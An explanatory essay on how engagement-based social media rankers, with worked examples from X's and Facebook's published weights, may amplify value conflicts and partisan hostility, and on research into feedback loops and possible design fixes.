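# How optimising for engagement amplifies conflicts among human values, and how to design against it

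## How feeds are ranked and how values come into conflict

A social media feed is the list of posts a person scrolls through on Facebook, X, TikTok or a similar service. The simplest kind shows posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use a ranker instead, which scores candidate posts separately for each user and puts them in order. Engineers build a ranker to maximise a quantity called its objective. On most platforms the objective is mainly engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. Critics think this design shows people more of what offends them and worsens relations between political camps.

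Suppose a user who cares about protecting forests sees a post that calls conservationists parasites and writes an angry reply. The platform logs the reply, and the ranker raises its estimate of how likely she is to reply to such posts. Because likely replies raise a post's score, several more of these posts appear near the top of her feed the next day. X had this problem on a large scale. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the company knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He added that X had changed its handling of replies in July to favour friends' posts, which by his own figure had cut ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response) by an order of magnitude.

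### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that what engineers train these systems to do is fairly easy to understand, even though companies keep some details secret. X is unusually open, and X (2026) released code for its "For You" feed with notes on each stage. The May 2026 version has four main steps.

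The ranker first gathers candidate posts, some of them recent posts from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. To find the posts from strangers, a model turns the user's past reactions into a list of numbers and each post into another list. It scores each post by multiplying the corresponding entries in the two lists and adding up the results, which is called a dot product, and picks the posts with the highest scores. If the two entries stood for politics and sport, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a political post at (0.8, 0.2) and only 0.18 with a sports post at (0.1, 0.9). Real systems use many more entries, which the model learns from data and which seldom stand for anything so easy to name. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from people she has blocked.

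Next, a second model estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, and blocking or reporting the author. It estimates a single probability for replying, which covers both furious and friendly replies.

The third step combines these predictions into a single score:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

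A weight sets how much one kind of predicted reaction counts towards a post's score. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The post about parasites, with a 1% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, scores 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.61 and ranks above the photo. If both weights were 1, the same user would see the photo ranked first, by 0.11 to 0.07. X gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights, which pushes down posts that a user would probably dislike, but this only catches dislike that people express with those buttons. If someone argues with a post but doesn't block its author, the ranker still receives mostly positive evidence.

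Finally, the ranker makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, then sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

X has revised its code since then. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced changes meant to reduce the feed's reliance on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The basic design seems to have survived. Mick, a user who follows each code release, described in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* a December version that still scored posts by weighted predictions of what people would do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) says that social media timelines and online shops' product displays generally work the same way, by scoring a large set of candidates, selecting the best and showing them in descending order.

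### Why platforms chose engagement

Money is a large part of why platforms rank feeds by engagement. De Pasquale and her co-authors write that recommender systems make their profit by increasing engagement, and the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* quotes a description of engaged users as "the key to Facebook's business". *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) also cites several earlier studies in which engagement-ranked feeds retained more users than chronological ones.

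Platforms also optimise for engagement for a practical reason, which would apply even to a platform with no shareholders. A prediction model needs a very large number of examples with the right answer already recorded, and clicks and likes supply these at no extra cost. The computational social scientist Ziv Epstein said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that "engagement is easy to measure". It is much harder to train a model on whether people are glad, three months later, that they spent their evenings on the service. De Pasquale and colleagues note that researchers have tried to optimise for such long-term outcomes, and that the data are sparse and arrive late.

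Engagement is often a decent guide to people's preferences, because people mostly press "like" on things they like. Reactions whose meaning is less clear are harder to interpret, and this is a particular problem if the ranker gives them a lot of weight.

### What people do and what they say they want

In economics, a person's revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants, and her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. A ranker that maximises engagement relies almost entirely on revealed preferences, on the assumption that someone who reacts to a post would like more of the same. Musk acknowledged a weakness in this assumption in September 2024, as NDTV's *Elon Musk Reveals How X Algorithm Works* reported. He wrote that X counted forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it, and that if the real motive was outrage, "we are currently not smart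 enough to realise that".

People can usually tell content that tends to draw engagement from content they think an ideal feed should put first. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between the two. They also judged the feed as a whole, for instance by its balance of perspectives. X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a preference about the mix has no obvious place in the pipeline's prediction step.

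Stated preferences are not necessarily people's real ones. People give survey answers that make them look good, and someone who asks for more foreign reporting may scroll past it every time. Some of what the young adults said was about what other people should see rather than what they wanted for themselves. Behaviour is ambiguous too. The user who replied to the post about parasites may think such claims need rebutting, in which case her reply did express something she cares about. Even then, her reply doesn't show that she wants to see more posts like it.

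Researchers were surprisingly late to study how far rankers depart from users' stated preferences. The literature review in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found almost no earlier studies of how well ranking satisfied those preferences relative to a simple baseline such as a chronological feed.

### Schwartz's circle of values

To show that a post clashes with someone's values, a researcher needs a list of values and an account of which ones conflict. Much of the recent work on feeds takes both from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The current version of his theory has 19 basic values, which he treats as broad motives that people in all cultures recognise and that guide them across different situations. He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite values tend to conflict because acting on one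 makes it harder to act on the other.

Self-direction, the freedom to form one's own ideas and decide one's own actions, sits across from security, which covers personal safety and a stable society. A proposal to let the police read private messages sets these two against each other. Universalism, which takes in tolerance, concern for people far away and the protection of nature, sits across from power, meaning control over other people and over resources. A plan to open a mine in a protected forest would do for that pair. (The 19-value version divides some of these further. Power, for example, splits into dominance and resources.)

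Almost everyone holds all of these values to some degree, but people prioritise them differently. They can therefore disagree over the police proposal even if they all care about both safety and freedom. These differences in priority are also why Schwartz's scheme suits the study of rankers better than a plain list of good things. A feed has a limited number of places near the top, so a ranker that fills them with posts expressing one value leaves less room for posts expressing the opposite value.

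The resulting feed favours some values over others, even though the formula for the score contains no term for any value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that engagement ranking promotes whatever excites, surprises or provokes, which tilts feeds towards short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty. A newest-first feed isn't neutral either, because it favours people who post often.

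### Inner conflict, disagreement and hostility

Conflict over values can mean several things here, and a ranker may affect one of them while leaving the others alone.

One conflict is within a single person, between the values she holds and the values in the posts she reacts to. Researchers can detect it by comparing her answers to a values questionnaire with her likes and replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found this conflict among 715 users of X. Three of the researchers explain in an article reprinted by Stuff that people mostly engage by liking, but that their replies often go to posts that clash with their values. The newsletter essay *Don't Feed It* describes the same conflict in the first person, saying that the algorithm will make you mad if you let it and that the writer keeps letting it.

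Disagreement between groups is different from hostility between them. Two groups disagree when, for example, they want different tax rates or rank security and self-direction differently, and a survey of their positions will show how far apart they are. Hostility concerns how people regard those on the other side. Two neighbours can disagree about a mine for twenty years and still lend each other tools. If one of them comes to see the other as contemptible, hostility has grown although neither has changed position.

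Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, treat disagreement and conflict as a basic feature of democracy that need not do harm. They worry about disagreement that hardens into loyalty to one's own side and hostility to the other. They cite research linking this to lower social trust, more political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms, greater difficulty in reaching compromises and, at worst, political violence. The link to violence is disputed, and they acknowledge that other scholars find only limited evidence that people who dislike the opposing party more are more willing to accept violence or undemocratic conduct. Making everyone agree would be a strange goal for a social media company, and most experiments on feeds try to reduce hostility instead.

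### Measuring dislike

This hostility is usually called affective polarisation, which means dislike of the opposing political side, as distinct from disagreement on policy. Researchers most often measure it with a feeling thermometer. They ask a person to rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtract one rating from the other. Someone who rates her own side 80 and the other side 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. If she later rates the other side 30, the gap falls to 50. It would also fall to 50 if she lowered her own side's rating to 70 and kept the other side's at 20, so it helps to look at both ratings behind any reported change.

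Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If half the members of a group each have a gap of 40 degrees and the other half each have a gap of 80, the average is 60 and everyone is 20 degrees away from it, so the standard deviation is 20 degrees. A redesign that narrowed every gap by 2 degrees would have an effect of 0.1 SD.

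Real effects tend to be smaller than that. In a field trial by Stray and colleagues, alternative rankers narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. The gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past few decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. On a broader index, which also included questions about social distance from the other party, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 49th. Either figure alone could easily give a reader the wrong impression of the effect's size.

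### What it means to amplify a conflict

Saying that a ranker amplifies conflict means that the conflict already exists and the ranker changes how much of it people see, feel or produce. This is a weaker claim than saying that the ranker causes conflict. People disagreed about forests, taxes and policing long before social media feeds were ranked.

Amplification, in the strict sense, is how much more of some kind of content a ranker shows users than a baseline feed would. The baseline is usually the newest-first list of posts from followed accounts. If 4 in 100 posts are insulting in the baseline feed and 10 in 100 are in the ranked feed, the ranker amplifies insults by a factor of 2.5. A claim of amplification needs a stated baseline, because a high share of insults might only reflect the accounts the user chose to follow.

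What people see in a feed may or may not change how they feel. A ranker could double the number of insults in a feed without changing how warmly its readers rate each side on a feeling thermometer. But a reader who meets the other side mainly through its angriest members may come to think the two sides are further apart than they are. The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows* suggests that such "false polarization" could itself increase political conflict, though it calls the effect of amplification on offline polarisation "hotly contested".

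Ranking also affects what people write. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creators move towards formats and topics that earn engagement, including emotionally charged and sensational ones. If contempt for conservationists brings an author a large audience, he has a reason to write more of it, and other people who want an audience can see that it worked. The supply of hostile posts then rises, and some of them will reach the baseline feed too, so a comparison of the two feeds would miss that part of the effect.

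## Which reactions a feed rewards and whether conflict earns them

An engagement ranker favours conflict only if its weights reward the kinds of reaction that conflict produces and people react in those ways more often to provocative posts than to others. Leaks and published code have made the weights of two large platforms fairly well known. It's less clear what people react to, and some recent studies found that hostile posts got no extra engagement.

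### How a weight can reverse the order of two posts

Each predicted reaction adds its weight times its probability to a post's score. In an invented case with only two reactions, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has 13.5. Post A is a picture of a puppy, posted by a user's friend who just got it. The ranker predicts a 10% chance that the user will like it and a 0.5% chance that he will reply. Post B comes from a stranger and calls everyone who voted for the user's party an idiot. The ranker predicts a 2% chance that he will like it and a 3% chance that he will reply.

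- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415

The insult scores about three and a half times as much as the puppy, although the puppy would draw about twice as many reactions in total.

This result depends on the reply weight. If that weight is w, post A scores 0.05 + 0.005w and post B scores 0.01 + 0.03w. The scores are equal when 0.04 = 0.025w, or w = 1.6, and the user sees the insult before the puppy if the weight is any higher. More generally, B overtakes A once the reply weight divided by the like weight exceeds A's lead in likes divided by B's lead in replies, which here is 0.08 / 0.025, or 3.2.

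If every post had the same chance of a reply, even a reply weight of a thousand would not change their order. A high reply weight therefore promotes conflict only if the posts that get unusually many replies tend to be provocative. Some of them will be ordinary requests for recommendations, such as for a good plumber.

A large weight may also just compensate for a rare reaction. 404 Media reports that replies made up 6.8% of interactions in the sample of X users whose values Epstein and colleagues compared with their feeds. Suppose for simplicity that all the other interactions were likes, with a weight of 0.5 each. For every 100 interactions, likes would then contribute 46.6 points in total. Replies with the same weight would contribute only 3.4, so engineers who want replies to count for much have to give them a larger weight. A weight of about 7 would make the two contributions equal,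 and a weight of 13.5 would give replies 91.8 points, about twice as many as likes.

### Facebook's points for comments and angry faces

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive reading and watching. The weights it gave to each reaction became public in 2021, after the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported that a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text for five, and a "significant" comment for thirty. Facebook then adjusted these points according to how closely the two people were connected. The thirty-to-one ratio between a significant comment and a like is far above the 3.2 at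 which the insult ranks above the puppy.

In the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the same leak to trace how Facebook weighted the angry face, one of the emoji reactions. From 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes. It cut the angry face to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

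The angry face is an unusually clear case because the company can infer something about the user's mood from it without analysing any text, as it would have to do with a comment. Setting the emoji's weight to zero therefore leaves the reward for angry comments in place. On Facebook's 2018 scale, one significant comment counted as much as six angry faces.

### Twitter's and X's published weights

Twitter, as X was then called, published its weights in the spring of 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had done this before. Engineers change the weights too often to keep them in the code, so Twitter published them in a file separate from the code it released. It had already revised that file once by the time he wrote.

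The revision probably explains why early and later accounts of the weights differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, written by NYU's CSMaP soon after the release, valued a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, on a personal website, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. If both are right, Twitter halved the reply weight within days, but a reply still counted 27 times as much as a like.

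A reply that the post's author then engaged with also had a weight of 75. If the stranger who posted the insult likes to fight with his critics, and the user has a 0.5% chance of writing a reply that he answers, this adds 75 × 0.005 = 0.375 to the post's score and nearly doubles it. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* concludes that controversial content "systematically outranks agreeable content", but the weights alone can't establish that, because the weight of 75 applies equally when an author asks for advice and thanks everyone who gives it.

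X rebuilt its system and released the new code on 20 January 2026. Musk had promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new design relies on a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which X adapted from its Grok-1 model. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that this first release left out the weights. X published them on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab.

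By then the model was making about sixty predictions for each post, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) gives the fullest list of weights, and its figures match those Antipov and JOPR took from the code. The last column below comes from Mick, who read the early December release. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, December 2026 |
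|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Quoting the post | – | 5 | – |
| Sending it by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Copying its link to share | – | 20 | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
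| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | – | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who have already done so. After the August release, people on X began to write that one report cancelled 468 likes (234 / 0.5 = 468), and X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. According to the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On an average post, then, the term for reports takes away less than half of what the term for likes adds (468 / 1,000 = 0.468).

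The weights also reflect how often people take each action, according to a comment in the code that Foreground Digital points to, so they aren't a scale of how much X values each reaction either. This may be why muting an author counts against a post more than blocking them does, although blocking is the more drastic step.

In the rough calculation above, replies and likes contribute equally when a reply's weight is about 7, so at a weight of 5 replies contribute somewhat less than likes overall, which is a real change from 2023. A reply still counts for ten times as much as a like, however, so post A scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 and post B scores 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which lowers B's score to 0.12, but B still ranks first.

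The negative weights could change this even if users rarely press "not interested". If the user has a 1 in 700 chance of pressing it on the insult and no chance of pressing it on the puppy, B's score falls just below A's. X has since made the button more powerful, and Mick traced four increases in its weight between August and December, but it still only helps when people press it.

People who watch an argument without joining in can also raise its score. Narayanan thought it a good sign that Twitter's 2023 formula didn't seem to include how long people linger on a post, because ranking by lingering promotes "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". X's 2026 formula does include it, at 0.004 points per second. JOPR calculates that 125 seconds of viewing would match a like that was certain to happen, but likes are seldom certain. If the model predicts viewing time in plain seconds,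 a post predicted to hold someone's attention for ten seconds gains 0.04 points, nearly as much as the puppy gains from its 10% chance of a like. JOPR warns that the real contribution depends on how X scales its predictions.

### The boost for friends' posts

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier announced a "small tweak" to X that would show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them back. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier said X's ranker had lacked data on who was friends with whom, so friends appeared less often in people's replies, which had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers.

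A month later, Bier credited this change with a tenfold fall in ragebait. He wrote that the system's reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that X had given that predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post".

The published code doesn't show a fifteenfold boost. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, so the weight becomes 20, which is four times as large. The addition applies only to original posts by mutuals, and it leaves the weights of all other reactions alone. (Bier may have been describing an earlier version, or using "15x" loosely for "plus 15".)

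In the puppy example, with X's August weights, the boost raises the friend's picture to 0.05 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.15, above the stranger's insult at 0.12. If the insult had come from someone the user follows who doesn't follow him back, it would avoid the discount for strangers and still rank first, with 0.16. If the friend herself had posted the insult, it would score 0.01 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.61. The change moves friends' posts up, including the ones that start arguments, and strangers' ragebait drops only because friends' posts now rank above it. A user with few mutuals should notice little difference.

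No one outside X appears to have measured the effect on ragebait. Bier's statement, as 404 Media quotes it, doesn't define ragebait or explain how X counted it. The nearest thing to an outside check is a count of one person's feed, reported in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Accounts he followed supplied 37% of the first 300 items after the change, up from 27% before. This suggests that the boost changed his feed, but it could have done so without reducing the number of infuriating posts. A tenfold fall is a very large effect for an added term in one part of a formula, and I would want to see how X defined ragebait before relying on the figure.

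Mick reports that X has since gone further by labelling posts that push people to reply, and that X's description of the label says predicted replies "are not counted" when ranking those posts. He couldn't confirm that this is in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. The label also seems to be aimed at people who ask for replies, which many provocative posts don't do. Two other measures are more closely related to hostility. Posts that X labels as insulting someone no longer reach people who don't follow the author. X has also written a "negativity" penalty but hasn't switched it on. It would mark a stranger's post down by 70% if reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if unusually many people clicked its link.

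### Studies in which conflict drew more reactions

The best-known evidence that conflict earns engagement comes from *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, in which Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", and found that each additional one went with about 20% more retweets. The tweets spread mostly among people with similar politics, so the retweets were largely a sign of agreement.

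Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-Group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media*, looked at about 2.7 million posts on Facebook and Twitter by American news outlets and members of Congress. The odds that someone would share a post rose by about 67% with each word that referred to the opposing political side. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of political posts on X during the 2024 presidential election, interprets this finding to mean that attacks on the other party draw more interaction than praise for one's own.

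Both of the older studies are correlational. A post that names the other party may also be about bigger news, which people would have shared anyway. On a ranked feed, the number of shares also depends on how many people the ranker showed the post to, so a post could get twice as many shares without anyone being more inclined to share it.

Experiments can avoid this problem. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which volunteers installed a browser extension that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group over six weeks. This group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. That is the best evidence that a company may lose money by reducing toxicity, but it concerns people's total use and doesn't show whether a toxic post draws more replies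 than a polite one.

Posts can draw hostile reactions without being hostile themselves. In *F*** You Biden*, Republican posts contained more toxic language, but Democratic posts attracted more toxic replies. The difference came from replies across party lines, which were more toxic than replies from the author's own side. A fairly mild post can therefore draw toxic replies if it reaches readers from the other party, and a ranker that predicts only whether someone will reply can favour showing it to them. A filter that looks for insults in the original post would miss this.

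### Studies in which it did not

More recent work on X, by contrast, found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, though political posts got more than non-political ones. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify the hostile posts, which were those that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, among them hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices.

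If that holds generally, an engagement ranker would promote hostile and moderate political posts equally, but people would still see more hostility. Before the experiment changed anyone's feed, 32% of the posts participants viewed were political and a third of those were hostile, so hostile political posts made up nearly 11% of everything they saw. If a ranker doubled the share of political posts and the same proportion of them were hostile, that figure would rise to about 21%. Piccardi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and think engagement ranking is probably already amplifying hostile political posts.

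This result calls for caution because the comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance, and because X's ranker had already selected the posts. A hostile post usually appears near the top only if the ranker predicts it will get about as much engagement as the posts it competes with, so similar engagement among the displayed posts is partly what a working ranker would produce. In a newest-first feed, which doesn't select posts for their appeal, hostile posts might do better or worse than moderate ones.

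The same experiment also provides evidence on whether reducing hostility lowers engagement. When the researchers pushed hostile posts down the feed for a week, they found no statistically significant change in likes, reposts, replies or time spent on X. This seems to conflict with the result of the earlier experiment that hid toxic content. The two experiments differed in length, platforms and what they removed, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Piccardi and colleagues say that a larger study might find an effect, but probably a small one.

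The result was starker on Bluesky, a smaller network whose users can choose their own ranking algorithms. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment there by a team including William Brady, who led the 2017 study of moral-emotional words. An engagement-based ranker showed people more posts with emotional, moral or partisan content, but those people didn't interact with such posts any more than other participants did. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with these posts or with toxic ones.

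*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) examined posts by news organisations in six countries. Negative political posts got about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments than other political posts. For non-political news, negativity made no difference. In the study's simulations, negative news accounted for only about 10% to 13% of all engagement. This counts against the idea that people are drawn to bad news as such, but the study doesn't address hostility between groups. A report of a flood is negative without attacking anyone, and the study's measure would miss mockery written in a cheerful tone.

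These studies also count different reactions. On X, the clash between people's values and the posts they react to appeared mainly in replies. Likes are much more common, so a difference in replies can easily go unnoticed in a measure of total engagement. That difference will still affect the ranking if a reply has ten times the weight of a like.

### How a few people can supply most of the reactions

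A provocative post can attract many replies even though nearly everyone ignores it. If 1,000 people see an ordinary post and each has a 0.5% chance of replying, it gets about 5 replies. Suppose the same people also see an insult. 950 of them find it tiresome and have only a 0.1% chance of replying, but the other 50 love an argument and have a 30% chance. The insult gets about 16 replies, 1 from the large group and 15 from the small one.

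The insult drew three times as many replies as the ordinary post, even though 95% of people were less likely to reply to it. Researchers who count replies per post will therefore reach a different result from those who study how a typical person behaves, and both results will be correct. A small sample of users might include none of the 50 people who account for the insult's extra replies.

Real users seem to be divided in a similar way. In *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, the most active 1% of commenters and the rest of the most active tenth were both significantly more likely to post uncivil comments than the least active 40%. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) found a similar pattern in national surveys. On both Facebook and X, people with the strongest partisan feelings posted about politics most often, and people with mixed feelings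 about both parties were among the least active. The pattern on X held despite a large change in who was using the site, with the most active partisans being mainly Democrats in 2020 and mainly Republicans in 2024.

Brady calls this a "massive asymmetry". Kellogg Insight reports that small groups dominate both the writing of extreme posts on Bluesky and the engagement with them, and that rankers spread these posts further by amplifying signals from the community as a whole. If a ranker simply favours posts with many replies, the 50 people who love an argument determine what the other 950 see.

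This explanation applies less directly to X, which predicts each user's reactions separately. A perfect model would learn that the 950 don't reply to insults and would show insults only to the 50. JOPR notes that the weighted formula doesn't include the number of likes a post already has. The minority can therefore affect everyone else's feed only if its behaviour influences the predictions made for other people.

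People who use X a lot could influence what others see, because the model learns from everyone's reactions and heavy users give it far more to learn from. In the sample that Piccardi and colleagues studied, participants viewed a mean of 158 posts a day but a median of 94, as we'd expect if a few people scroll far more than the rest. Antipov reports X's explanation that someone's reaction mainly affects what it recommends to people who behave similarly. That limits the spread, but a quiet user who follows the same politicians as a habitual arguer may look similar enough to be shown some of the same posts. This seems most likely for people who rarely react to anything, since X has little evidence of their own tastes.

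The minority also writes many of the posts. Even a ranker that predicted everyone's reactions perfectly could only choose from what people had posted, and the most partisan users write a large share of political posts. A quiet user who is interested in politics would still see a good deal of hostility because moderate people had written so little.

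## How the effect grows as rankers, readers and writers adapt

So far the ranker, the reader's tastes and the supply of posts have been fixed. In practice, platforms retrain their rankers on reactions to their own feeds, readers may come to like or loathe what they often see, and writers notice which posts do well. Each of these changes can enlarge a small initial advantage for the hostile post, but the evidence that this happens on real platforms is much stronger for some changes than for others.

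### A ranker that retrains on one reader's reactions

Suppose 10% of the posts in a reader's feed are hostile, and she reacts to 3% of those and 2% of the rest. After each round, the ranker gives each kind of post a share of the next feed equal to its share of her reactions. For every 100 posts in the first feed, the hostile ones get 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 reactions and the others get 90 × 0.02 = 1.8. Hostile posts therefore make up 0.3 / 2.1, or 14%, of the second feed.

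The ratio of hostile posts to other posts grows by half in every round, because the reader responds to 3% of hostile posts and 2% of the others. After n rounds the ratio is (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ. Hostile posts make up 46% of the feed after five rounds and 86% after ten, although the reader's tastes haven't changed and she still ignores 97% of the hostile posts she sees.

The table compares this result with three versions of the example in which something holds the loop back.

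| Hostile share of the feed | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing holds it back | 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| A fifth of the feed is random | 10% | 13% | 28% | 42% | 50% |
| The reader gets bored | 10% | 14% | 35% | 47% | 50% |
| The platform caps hostile posts at 15% | 10% | 14% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The second row shows exploration, which means showing some posts regardless of predicted reactions. These posts are drawn at random from a pool in which 10% are hostile. Exploration on this scale slows the loop and keeps hostile posts from filling the feed, but they still eventually make up half of it. Choosing half the posts at random would limit the hostile share to about 16%, but few people would enjoy the resulting feed.

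In the third row, the reader's reaction rate to hostile posts falls by 0.1 percentage points for every 4 points that their share of the feed rises above 10%. When hostile posts fill half the feed, she reacts to 2% of them, the same rate as for other posts, and their share stops growing. A cap works faster and more predictably than either, but the platform needs a reliable way to recognise hostile posts.

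The loop also depends on an initial difference in reaction rates between kinds of post. On X, Piccardi and colleagues found that reaction rates differed between political and non-political posts but not between hostile and moderate political posts, so the loop there would favour political posts in general.

### When the reader's tastes change too

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if exposure also changes how much a reader likes something. In the simplest version of their model, her interest in an item or category after each showing is

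new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

where k and b are constants. If k is 0.1 and b is zero, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing. If k is −0.1, it shrinks to about 0.35 and heads towards zero. Boredom corresponds to a negative k, and as long as k stays between −2 and 0 the interest settles at a fixed level.

They call an interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that, with some randomness in the reader's behaviour, interest in any item a ranker keeps showing will degenerate under fairly mild conditions. Roughly, strong interest must always have some chance of becoming stronger, and weak interest some chance of becoming weaker.

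One simulation compared five rankers, each of which showed a reader 5 items at a time from a pool of 100. Clicking on an item usually moved the reader's interest in one direction, and ignoring the item moved that interest in the other. Four of the rankers quickly narrowed their selection to about five items, while the fifth, which chose at random, did not. A ranker with perfect knowledge of the reader's interests caused faster degeneration than rankers that had to learn them from clicks, so better prediction can make the problem worse.

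In these simulations, adding a little random exploration to the perfectly informed ranker sped up the degeneration, because the ranker happened to find items that the reader could get hooked on faster. Adding more slowed it down again. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous exploration together with a pool of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to appear very often. A social media feed has plenty of new posts, but this helps less if the reader's interest attaches to a kind of post, such as insults to conservationists, rather than to individual posts.

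Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas a real ranker uses someone's reaction to one item to predict their reaction to similar ones. Their own model uses the dot-product scores common in real systems and assumes, in the words of Facebook (2021), that users have "a slight inclination to reinforce their opinion". A reader is a little more likely than the ranker predicts to like an item with a positive score, and a little less likely to like one with a negative score. The ranker updates its estimate to match, the scores move further from zero, and the reader's tastes shift again.

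They proved that this process leaves a reader's preferences unchanged only if the reader has none to begin with, and that it moves any other reader further from that neutral state. In simulations with 100,000 items, a reader initially inclined towards a rare type of problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the pool. Ordinary items that resembled the rare type led the reader to it. Making the ranker update its estimates more cautiously weakened the effect.

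Both sets of results depend heavily on the assumption that liking something makes people like it more. For example, the reader in the second model never gets tired of anything, so it's unsurprising that her preferences keep growing. The mathematics establishes what follows from this assumption, but experiments are needed to test whether people behave this way.

### Does this loop run on real platforms?

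Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a trial on Facebook's video recommendations. Facebook's rules allow videos with borderline nudity, and the trial covered users for whom these had averaged more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week. For three weeks, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the feeds of another 37,000 unchanged. The first group saw progressively fewer of these videos than the second, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

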